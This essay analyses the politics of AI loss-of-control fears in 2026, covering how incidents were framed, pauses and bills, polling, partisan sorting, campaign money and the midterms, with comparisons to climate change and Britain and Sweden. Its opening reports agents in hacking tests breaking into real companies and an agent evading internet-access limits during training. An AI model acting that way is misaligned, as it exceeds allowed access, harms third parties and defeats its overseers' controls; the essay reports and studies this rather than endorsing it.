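Many people could reasonably see the same events as ordinary security failures. Engineers testing a system's hacking ability tell it to break into things. If they accidentally leave it a way to reach real companies, it may break into those instead. Anthropic described its own cases as the result of misconfigured tests. On this reading, the remedy is the familiar one of isolating the tests properly, watching them more closely and making companies pay for the damage.

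Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, partly blamed managers in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He called the test, and OpenAI's reported failure to contain the damage once it knew, "reckless". But he also wrote of "AI models going rogue" (quoted in LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*), which puts more of the blame on the technology. The same accident could support both interpretations, as happened with nuclear power after Three Mile Island.

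Companies have reasons to favor each of these readings. DeLeo and colleagues point out that people responsible for a disaster can shift the blame from human error to chance by claiming that nobody could have foreseen it. An AI company might therefore prefer to say that its agents surprised everyone. Or it might prefer to blame a bad setting, because customers will believe that engineers can fix a setting quickly.

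Treating the incident as a security failure explains how the agents could reach real companies, but it explains less well why hundreds of them joined an attack that had little to do with their assigned task. The company's own product got out, whereas in most break-ins an outsider gets in through a weakness that somebody left unfixed.

Whether the incidents continue after companies repair their tests should help to separate the two readings. If poor isolation was the whole problem, they should stop. If agents have learned to look for ways around restrictions, some should keep getting out. OpenAI had tightened its controls in August, but on 20 September an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. This is some evidence against the idea that the summer's incidents were just careless mistakes, though a sceptic can still reply that OpenAI's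 repair was poor.

Birkland (2018) warns against assuming that an event settles what the "real" problem is. Incidents give campaigners better material, but people with different views can use the same incident. Someone who wants a ban on superintelligence and someone who wants better security engineers can each cite the Hugging Face incident, and neither needs to mention the steps they disagree about.

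### Pauses, investigations and bills

The companies acted first, because they did not need a vote. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it stopped some training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training. OpenAI paused again after the incident of 20 September, this time for its most capable models. These pauses give some support to the everyday belief that "the board would stop it", but boards find it easier to stop a test that has just hurt another company than to cancel a finished product with a fault nobody has noticed.

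Hawley planned a Senate subcommittee investigation and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions. Bernie Sanders invited senators to a private briefing by Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the breach. Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission had started looking into AI companies before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, so not every investigation was a response to it.

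Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz and John Thune, both Republicans, negotiated a bipartisan safety bill. LaCasse cites sources who told the news site Semafor that Coxon's resignation was the main motive. So an unhappy employee's post, two months after the break-in, may have prompted the negotiations. Kingdon's broad definition of a focusing event would include the post because it covers symbols that catch on, but Birkland's would not, because the post was a warning and not a new accident. The post was also much easier to follow than METR's report, because anyone can understand a person leaving a well-paid job out of fear.

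OpenAI, too, urged Congress to pass "foundational" AI safety legislation, in an email to congressional offices on 9 September. Its support doesn't settle what the law should require. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, as the journalist Mulkern points out, both parties, the oil industry and environmental groups all agreed that Congress should act, but they still argued for over a year about what the law should require. If Congress took as long to act on AI as it did after the spill, it would pass a law in December 2027.

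California moved faster because its legislators had already introduced bills in early 2025. By mid-September Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two of them, SB 813 and AB 1405. The first requires the state to choose independent organisations to assess the risks of new AI models by 2028, and the second sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029. Neither requires companies to build a "kill switch". In 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required one. After Coxon resigned, Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, argued again for a federal law requiring one.

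The British campaign for a ban on superintelligence also had a bill ready, but the government didn't adopt it. In the United States, House Democrats discussed creating a committee on AI with the power to demand documents and testimony if they won the chamber in November. The main obstacle was other Democrats, who already sat on committees that oversee parts of AI and might lose influence. Oil spills caused similar trouble, because several House committees had a claim to oversee them.

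The tone of coverage changed sharply in September. Axios described an online panic and wrote that people outside the industry were treating the warnings as a safety alarm rather than a thought experiment. It added that Americans had been turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream subject. In July, Gizmodo had reported that candidates talked about AI more than about racism or Israel, and that public opinion on data centres had swung by 49 points in nine months. Nearly all of those months came before the breach, so the breach can't explain the swing.

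To study epidemics, DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of each disease in the *New York Times* and the Congressional Record, quarter by quarter from 1995. The same count for "loss of control" would show whether coverage lasted, and whether the debate grew steadily through 2026 or jumped after each incident.

### How important voters thought AI was

All this activity in Washington didn't make AI a leading issue for voters. In April, before the incidents, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff to name the three issues that would matter most to voters in November. Only 6% chose AI or data centres, while 93% chose inflation and the cost of living. In the week of the breach, Pew asked voters what they most wanted candidates to talk about, and economic issues came top (*Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms*, 2026).

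By October, 44% of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote. That put it eleventh out of 16 issues in Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), just behind gun policy and far behind the economy, at 84%. This figure can't be meaningfully compared with the staffers' 6%, because the staffers were guessing what voters cared about and could pick only three issues, while the voters rated every issue separately and could call all of them very important.

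Other polls from the autumn found strong opinions about what should happen with AI. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of voters were more likely to support a candidate who wanted stricter guardrails for AI. In a survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. People who hold these views can still base their vote on other issues, such as the price of petrol.

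Many voters probably cared more about petrol prices than about AI. Rowland (2026), in *Poll*, describes surveys in which voters picked their top three issues from a list. The share choosing inflation rose from 37% in March to 41% in August and 46% in October. Because voters had only three picks, every extra vote for inflation had to come from another issue, so AI was competing with rising prices while AI incidents were in the news. Karlyn Bowman, who has studied American opinion since the 1970s, told Rowland that everyone feels price increases, but people rarely think about something as abstract as the national debt. Losing control of AI is at least as abstract as the debt, even after a real break-in.

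The order of voters' priorities had hardly changed just before the election on 3 November. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) ranks the economy, health care and the war with Iran at the top. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the economy and living costs were well ahead of AI, although 72% of people in another poll opposed an AI data centre in their community.

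Attention lasted longest among politicians. In Britain, ministers were still responding at the end of November, more than four months after the breach, when Andy Burnham announced his Cabinet committee on AI. Governments often set up such bodies at or just after the peak of public concern, so this one may mean that concern had already peaked. It could also keep officials working on AI after most voters have stopped thinking about Hugging Face.

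## How parties and voters take sides

Politicians kept talking about AI after most voters had gone back to worrying about prices, and voters can adopt a politician's view without hearing any argument for it. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about a local planning dispute may decide how to vote based on which neighbours have put up signs. A hard issue can therefore divide the parties even if hardly anyone in either party can explain it.

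### How voters follow leaders

John Zaller gave the standard account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). For a message to change someone's view, the person has to hear it and then accept it:

P(persuaded) = P(hears it) × P(accepts it, given that they hear it)

People who follow politics closely hear many more messages, but they also know which side each one comes from and reject most of what the other side says. Suppose a president calls a danger a hoax. With invented numbers, a Republican president's message might work like this:

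| | Hears it | Accepts it, if heard | Persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive Republican | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Inattentive Republican | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Inattentive Democrat | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Attentive Democrat | 90% | 5% | 5% |

The two inattentive voters end up 8 points apart, while the attentive ones end up nearly 70 points apart. When leaders of both parties agree, attentive people on both sides tend to move together. Zaller used the Vietnam War as an example. In 1964, when most leaders supported the war, attentive liberals and conservatives did too. By 1970 the leaders had split over it, and so had attentive liberals and conservatives.

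Experiments suggest that people follow their party even against their usual principles. Geoffrey Cohen (2003) found that liberal students favoured a harsh welfare policy if he told them Democrats supported it, and conservative students favoured a generous one if he told them Republicans did. The students thought they had decided based on their own principles. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope (2019) studied issues on which Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions at different times. Republicans' views shifted towards whichever position they were told he had taken.

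Over time, a person's opinion on the issue becomes a sign of belonging to a group. One voter's view of global warming has almost no effect on the climate, but it can affect how the voter's friends treat them. Once this happens, the issue is "easy" in Carmines and Stimson's sense, because people can respond to it by gut feeling.

### What happened to climate change

Climate change did not start out as a party issue in the United States. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised in his 1988 campaign to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that required emissions cuts from rich countries but not from developing ones such as China. When Gallup asked Americans that year whether the effects of global warming had already begun, about half of each party said yes.

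That autumn Bill Clinton's administration campaigned for what became the Kyoto Protocol. The psychologist Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after and found that national opinion had barely changed. But strong Democrats had become more convinced that warming was real, while strong Republicans hadn't, and the gap between them had grown from a few points to nearly 20.

By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had begun, compared with about 40% of Republicans. Until then, the gap had widened mostly because Democrats had become more convinced. Republican belief then fell further, to about 30% in 2010. In the autumn of 2026, Pew Research Center found that 66% of voters who supported Democratic candidates called environment and climate policy very important to their vote, as did 15% of those who supported Republicans.

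Republican leaders and the fossil fuel industry did a lot to encourage doubt about climate change. But Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, who studied decades of American news coverage, found that reporters quoted Democratic politicians on climate much more often than Republican ones, and that Republican voters' doubts grew after the Democratic messages appeared. People can evidently react against the views of politicians they dislike. Al Gore may have persuaded many Democrats but put off many Republicans simply because of who he was.

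A few Republicans supported action on climate change, but they didn't stop the parties from splitting over it. In 2008 the Republican Newt Gingrich appeared with Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House, in an advertisement urging action. He later called the appearance the dumbest thing he had done in years. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina who supported a carbon tax, lost his primary in 2010.

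### Whether AI is following the same path

Republicans used to be slightly more worried about AI than Democrats. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who worry about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026. The share among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) has a longer series on a milder question, which asks whether people are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. These are the shares who said they were more concerned, with independents counted in the party they lean towards:

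| | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% |

Since 2023 the difference between the parties on AI has swung by 20 points, from a 13-point Republican lead to a 7-point Democratic one. In YouGov's polling, the difference between liberals and conservatives also swung by 20 points. That is about seven points a year, whereas the climate gap grew by about three points a year between 1997 and 2008. The present gap on AI is still small because Republicans started ahead.

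Concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while barely changing among moderates in both parties. Zaller would expect this pattern, because strong ideologues usually follow politics more closely than moderates do, though the survey didn't measure attention directly.

Opinions about jobs have followed a similar pattern, which is a problem for campaigners who hoped that more immediate harms would stay out of party politics. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years. By 2026, the figures were 68% and 75%.

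Pew Research Center did the latest survey in June 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, so neither event can explain the reversal. Earlier cues may have contributed. Trump cancelled Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the heads of several technology companies had prominent seats at his inauguration.

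Another explanation doesn't require voters to have picked up any view about AI. People tend to worry more about how the government will handle a new danger when the other party is in charge. Republicans were more worried than Democrats under Biden, and Democrats became the more worried party under Trump.

Other evidence suggests that the parties haven't separated very far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to remove a ban on state AI laws from Trump's tax and spending bill. Like the 95–0 vote on climate, though, this vote was on a narrower question than whether the danger is real. Senators who cared about children's safety, musicians' voices or states' rights all had a reason to vote for the amendment.

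Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* provides the best polling evidence against the idea of sorting. The survey of 1,004 registered voters, which ended on 2 March 2026, found that 52% were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. The figure was higher among Republicans (58%), supporters of Trump's MAGA movement (61%) and very conservative voters (63%).

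This is hard to reconcile with YouGov's result, in which conservatives were the less worried group. The surveys used different samples and questions, and the phrase "take control" may draw agreement from people who already fear that somebody is trying to control them. Opinion may also have changed between March and the autumn. A single poll can't establish which party worries more about losing control of AI.

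### Three questions that polls run together

Someone can think that AI might destroy humanity, want the world to slow AI development, and still oppose slowing down unless China does too. Journalists often report all three opinions as "worry about AI", but the parties are more divided on some of them than on others.

Public First, a research firm in London, surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026 and grouped them by how they had voted in 2024. According to Rowland, 17% of each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The left was more likely than the right to see a "significant" risk (26% to 17%) and about equally likely to see a moderate one. The left was also more likely to favour a pause in AI development (58% to 44%).

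YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a wider gap a few days later, when it asked how serious the risks were. So did the Associated Press and NORC when they asked about the speed of development. The table puts these answers together. For Politico's poll, the party columns are the right and left by 2024 vote, and the first row adds up the three answers from "moderate" upwards:

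| | All | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (Politico) | 63% | 61% | 72% | 11 |
| The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov) | | 29% | 53% | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 64% | 54% | 76% | 22 |
| AI development should pause (Politico) | 48% | 44% | 58% | 14 |

In Politico's poll, the gap between the parties is only slightly wider on a pause than on the risk itself. Support drops at about the same rate in both parties between the two questions. The other two polls show wider gaps, but they don't mention extinction, so a Democrat who calls AI's risks very serious may be thinking about jobs or water.

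The clearest division is over China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that Americans in the same Politico poll were split on whether to slow down if the country might fall behind, and that Trump's voters especially wanted to keep the lead. The Los Angeles Times reports that slightly under half of adults in the AP-NORC poll thought competing with China should be a high priority for AI policy, with Republicans keener than Democrats. Most people in both parties agreed that the government should keep AI under human control.

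These answers are consistent, because someone can sensibly want both countries to stop without wanting their own to stop alone. When pollsters ask only about "a pause", respondents have to guess what China would do. If Republicans picture the United States pausing alone and Democrats picture a treaty, part of the 14-point gap comes from views about China's reliability rather than views about AI.

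A pollster could check this by randomly splitting a sample into three groups and asking each about a pause. The first group would hear nothing about other countries, the second would be told that China had agreed to pause too, and the third would be told that China had refused. If the gap between parties nearly disappeared in the second group, arguing about whether the risk is real would be the wrong way to win Republican support for a pause.

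Polls by campaign groups usually find more support for limits on AI than other polls do. The AI Policy Institute found 86% support for a guaranteed off switch. The Future of Life Institute found in 2025 that 64% of American adults thought superhuman AI should be delayed until it is proven safe or never built. Politico, which does not campaign on the issue, found 48% support for a pause.

The campaigners could have got these figures without cheating. An off switch sounds like a safety measure with no drawbacks, and "until it is proven safe" lets people imagine that the proof will come soon. A plain pause sounds more like giving something up. But sponsors choose the questions, so anyone reading a poll should check what respondents were told about the policy's drawbacks.

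Mentioning a tradeoff doesn't always divide the parties. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of Americans wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans. Gallup did the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with keeping America ahead of China, so the sponsor had no obvious interest in finding high support for such rules. But the question didn't mention a foreign rival.

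### The cues voters heard in 2026

Trump gave Republicans the strongest cue with his September post about a hoax. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that he also defended data centres, saying that people who want to live in "squalor" should not have one. Bernie Sanders gave the opposite cue when he proposed to ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that he also called the president's ignorance of AI "truly embarrassing". Whatever Republicans learn about AI from Sanders's remarks, they also learn that worrying about it goes with disliking Trump.

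But Republicans also heard warnings from their own side. Josh Hawley was investigating OpenAI, Katie Britt wanted criminal penalties for some chatbot companies, and Steve Bannon shared a stage with Sanders. Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governorship with Trump's support, backed state AI regulation. On Zaller's account, these dissenters matter because a Republican can accept a warning from Hawley without siding with the other party.

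Neither party had won the public's trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle it. Only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought their own party was better at it, and roughly three in ten of each chose neither. Two-thirds of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. People who don't trust their party on a subject may be slower to adopt its position.

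Money was another cue. In the United States a "super PAC" is a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Two networks of these committees fought over AI in 2026. The figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026):

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
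| Wants | Light federal rules | Stricter rules |
| Backers include | The investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in seats they could hardly lose, which makes its 85% success rate hard to compare with Public First's 59%. The groups opposed each other directly in a Democratic primary in New York in June, over Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law. Bores lost, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him.

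Leading the Future lost some support because of that victory. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes AI committees changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties, and both networks mostly stayed out of the general election.

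Both networks supported Republicans and Democrats, which should have made AI less partisan, but their donors' other spending made it more so. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, while Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, mostly to Republican campaigns. Elon Musk spent about $224 million on Republicans in Texas alone. Voters can see which party the industry's billionaires prefer without understanding how AI models are trained.

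It isn't clear that the money bought much loyalty. Leading the Future had spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Donalds before he supported the state rules its donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the Democrats it favoured, said that AI could cure cancer but "could also destroy our kids". Still, a group that wants Congress to do nothing needs fewer supporters there than one that wants a law, because most laws need 60 votes in the Senate.

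### What the November midterms showed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and AI was near the bottom of voters' reasons for their choice. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, said only 1% chose AI as what drove their vote. The Cato Institute (2026) cites in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* an October New York Times/Siena poll in which under 1% called AI and data centres the most important issue. Voters polled by Gallup ranked AI tenth out of eleven issues, ahead of only climate change.

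The same Cato Institute article reports that 55% of voters in Ohio, 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. This result and the finding that almost nobody put AI first can both be right, because an issue can affect someone's vote without being their top concern. More than half of voters in each of those three states also thought AI would hurt society.

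Data centres were the only part of AI that people could vote on directly. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Voters approved 27 measures against data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told *Newsweek* that he saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that voted for restrictions. But the Cato Institute points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, so the votes were not a national referendum.

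Explaining what data centres do didn't make people in Buchanan's focus groups like them. Participants called the buildings "soulless". When told that data centres keep satellite navigation and Netflix running, some replied that those services already worked fine and asked why more centres should be built.

Polls found a wider party gap on data centres than Persily saw in the local results. In a Quinnipiac University poll reported by WSHU, 85% of Democrats, 76% of independents and 55% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community. Pew Research Center asked voters how they felt about politicians who support building data centres nearby. Among voters who backed Democrats, 75% disliked such politicians. Among those who backed Republicans, 44% disliked them and 42% didn't mind either way. Republicans may oppose a local data centre without holding it against politicians who support it.

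Survey researchers writing in Talking Points Memo think the backlash against data centres helped Democrats. In their August survey, 48% of people opposed to data centres planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. Opposition was still linked to voting intention after they allowed for party, ideology and other characteristics. But one survey can't show whether the opposition or the voting intention came first, and some people may have turned against data centres because Democrats did.

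CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) adds that most Republicans also opposed a new data centre in their area, but most of those opponents still voted Republican. Party loyalty mattered more than the issue, as is common in American elections.

None of this was a vote on losing control of AI. When the researchers asked opponents of data centres for their reasons, 28% mentioned the environment and only 13% a broad distrust of AI or the industry. Sanders used the results to call for a national ban on data centres, but they can't be counted as public support for his ban on superintelligence.

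The losses of industry-backed candidates are also easy to overstate. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that committees funded by the two industries had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. Fairshake, a cryptocurrency committee, spent $166 million, three times as much as the AI committee Leading the Future, so these defeats are at least as much evidence about crypto as about AI. Republicans also had a bad year, with high prices and an unpopular war.

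The winners' speeches may matter more than the votes, because they give voters cues for the next election. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, talked on election night about technology billionaires building bunkers while warning of human extinction. Greg Casar, who had joined Sanders in proposing the ban on superintelligence, promised to protect Americans from "AI billionaires". If Democrats keep presenting the danger as something Republican donors are doing to everybody else, more Democrats will probably believe it is real and more Republicans will reject it, as happened with Gore.

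### Britain and Sweden

In Britain the main disagreement is between ministers and backbenchers. Politicians from several parties backed ControlAI's statement on extinction risk. A Labour MP introduced the bill to ban superintelligence, a Labour government rejected it, and Andy Burnham then warned that AI could outpace human control. Labour voters who follow the party's lead hear that the danger is real but the proposed ban is wrong, a position that is harder to adopt as a sign of party loyalty than "it's a hoax".

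For now, British politics also gives leaders less reason to take opposing positions. None of the main parties depends on AI billionaires the way the Republicans depended on Musk in Texas. But agreement among lawmakers can end quickly, as it did in the US Senate after 1997. If Burnham made AI control his signature policy, the opposition would have a reason to call it expensive or alarmist.

Swedish public debate about human extinction from AI has relied mostly on people outside the parties. Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, has warned about advanced AI in books and newspaper articles for more than ten years. Max Tegmark, a Swedish-American physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, also speaks to Swedish audiences. Carl-Henric Svanberg, a businessman, led the government's AI commission, whose 2024 report was mainly about helping Sweden compete.

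This leaves Swedish voters free to judge the warnings without going against their party, but it also means no party has promised to act on them. Technical questions have become partisan in Sweden before. In the 1970s the Centre Party built much of its appeal on opposing nuclear power. In a 1980 referendum on the issue, held after the accident at Three Mile Island, voters had three options, each linked to different parties.

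In Sweden's referendum on nuclear power, the Social Democrats and the conservative Moderates both wanted to finish building the reactors and phase them out later. They campaigned for separate options with almost the same text, but the Social Democrats' version added public ownership. Voters who knew nothing about reactors could still vote with their party. If Sweden's debate on AI is calmer than America's, it is probably because Swedish party leaders have not yet found a way to gain politically from the issue.

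### Whether sorting has begun

Sorting by party has probably begun in the United States, though it is at an early stage. The strongest evidence is that two separate series moved by 20 points in three years, and that in one of them liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans moved while moderates did not. Incidents alone would more likely have worried everyone, including moderates.

The gap between Democrats and Republicans in how much AI matters to their votes is weaker evidence of a partisan divide over AI than it looks. In Pew Research Center's autumn survey, 54% of Democratic voters and 34% of Republican voters called AI very important to their vote. But Saad notes that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did. Across the survey's 16 issues, the Democratic share was a median of 15 points higher, so the 20-point gap on AI is not much larger than usual, while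 the gap on climate was 51 points.

A change of president would be the best test of why the parties now differ on AI. If a Democrat wins in 2028 and Republicans become the more worried party again, the present gap was mostly about who was president. Pollsters could test Zaller's explanation much sooner by comparing people who follow politics closely with those who don't. If attentive Republicans and Democrats are no further apart on AI than inattentive ones, his explanation is wrong for this issue, and something else, such as where people live or how they use AI at work, is shaping their views.

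Republican votes in Congress will also help show whether AI safety is becoming a partisan issue. If a safety bill passes with many of them, and the members who voted for it survive their next primaries, they will have avoided what happened to Bob Inglis, who lost his primary after supporting action on climate change. Trump could shift partisan opinion on AI faster than anyone else. Barber and Pope's experiment suggests that if he said superintelligence frightened him, many Republicans would soon feel the same way and some Democrats would become suspicious of his motives.
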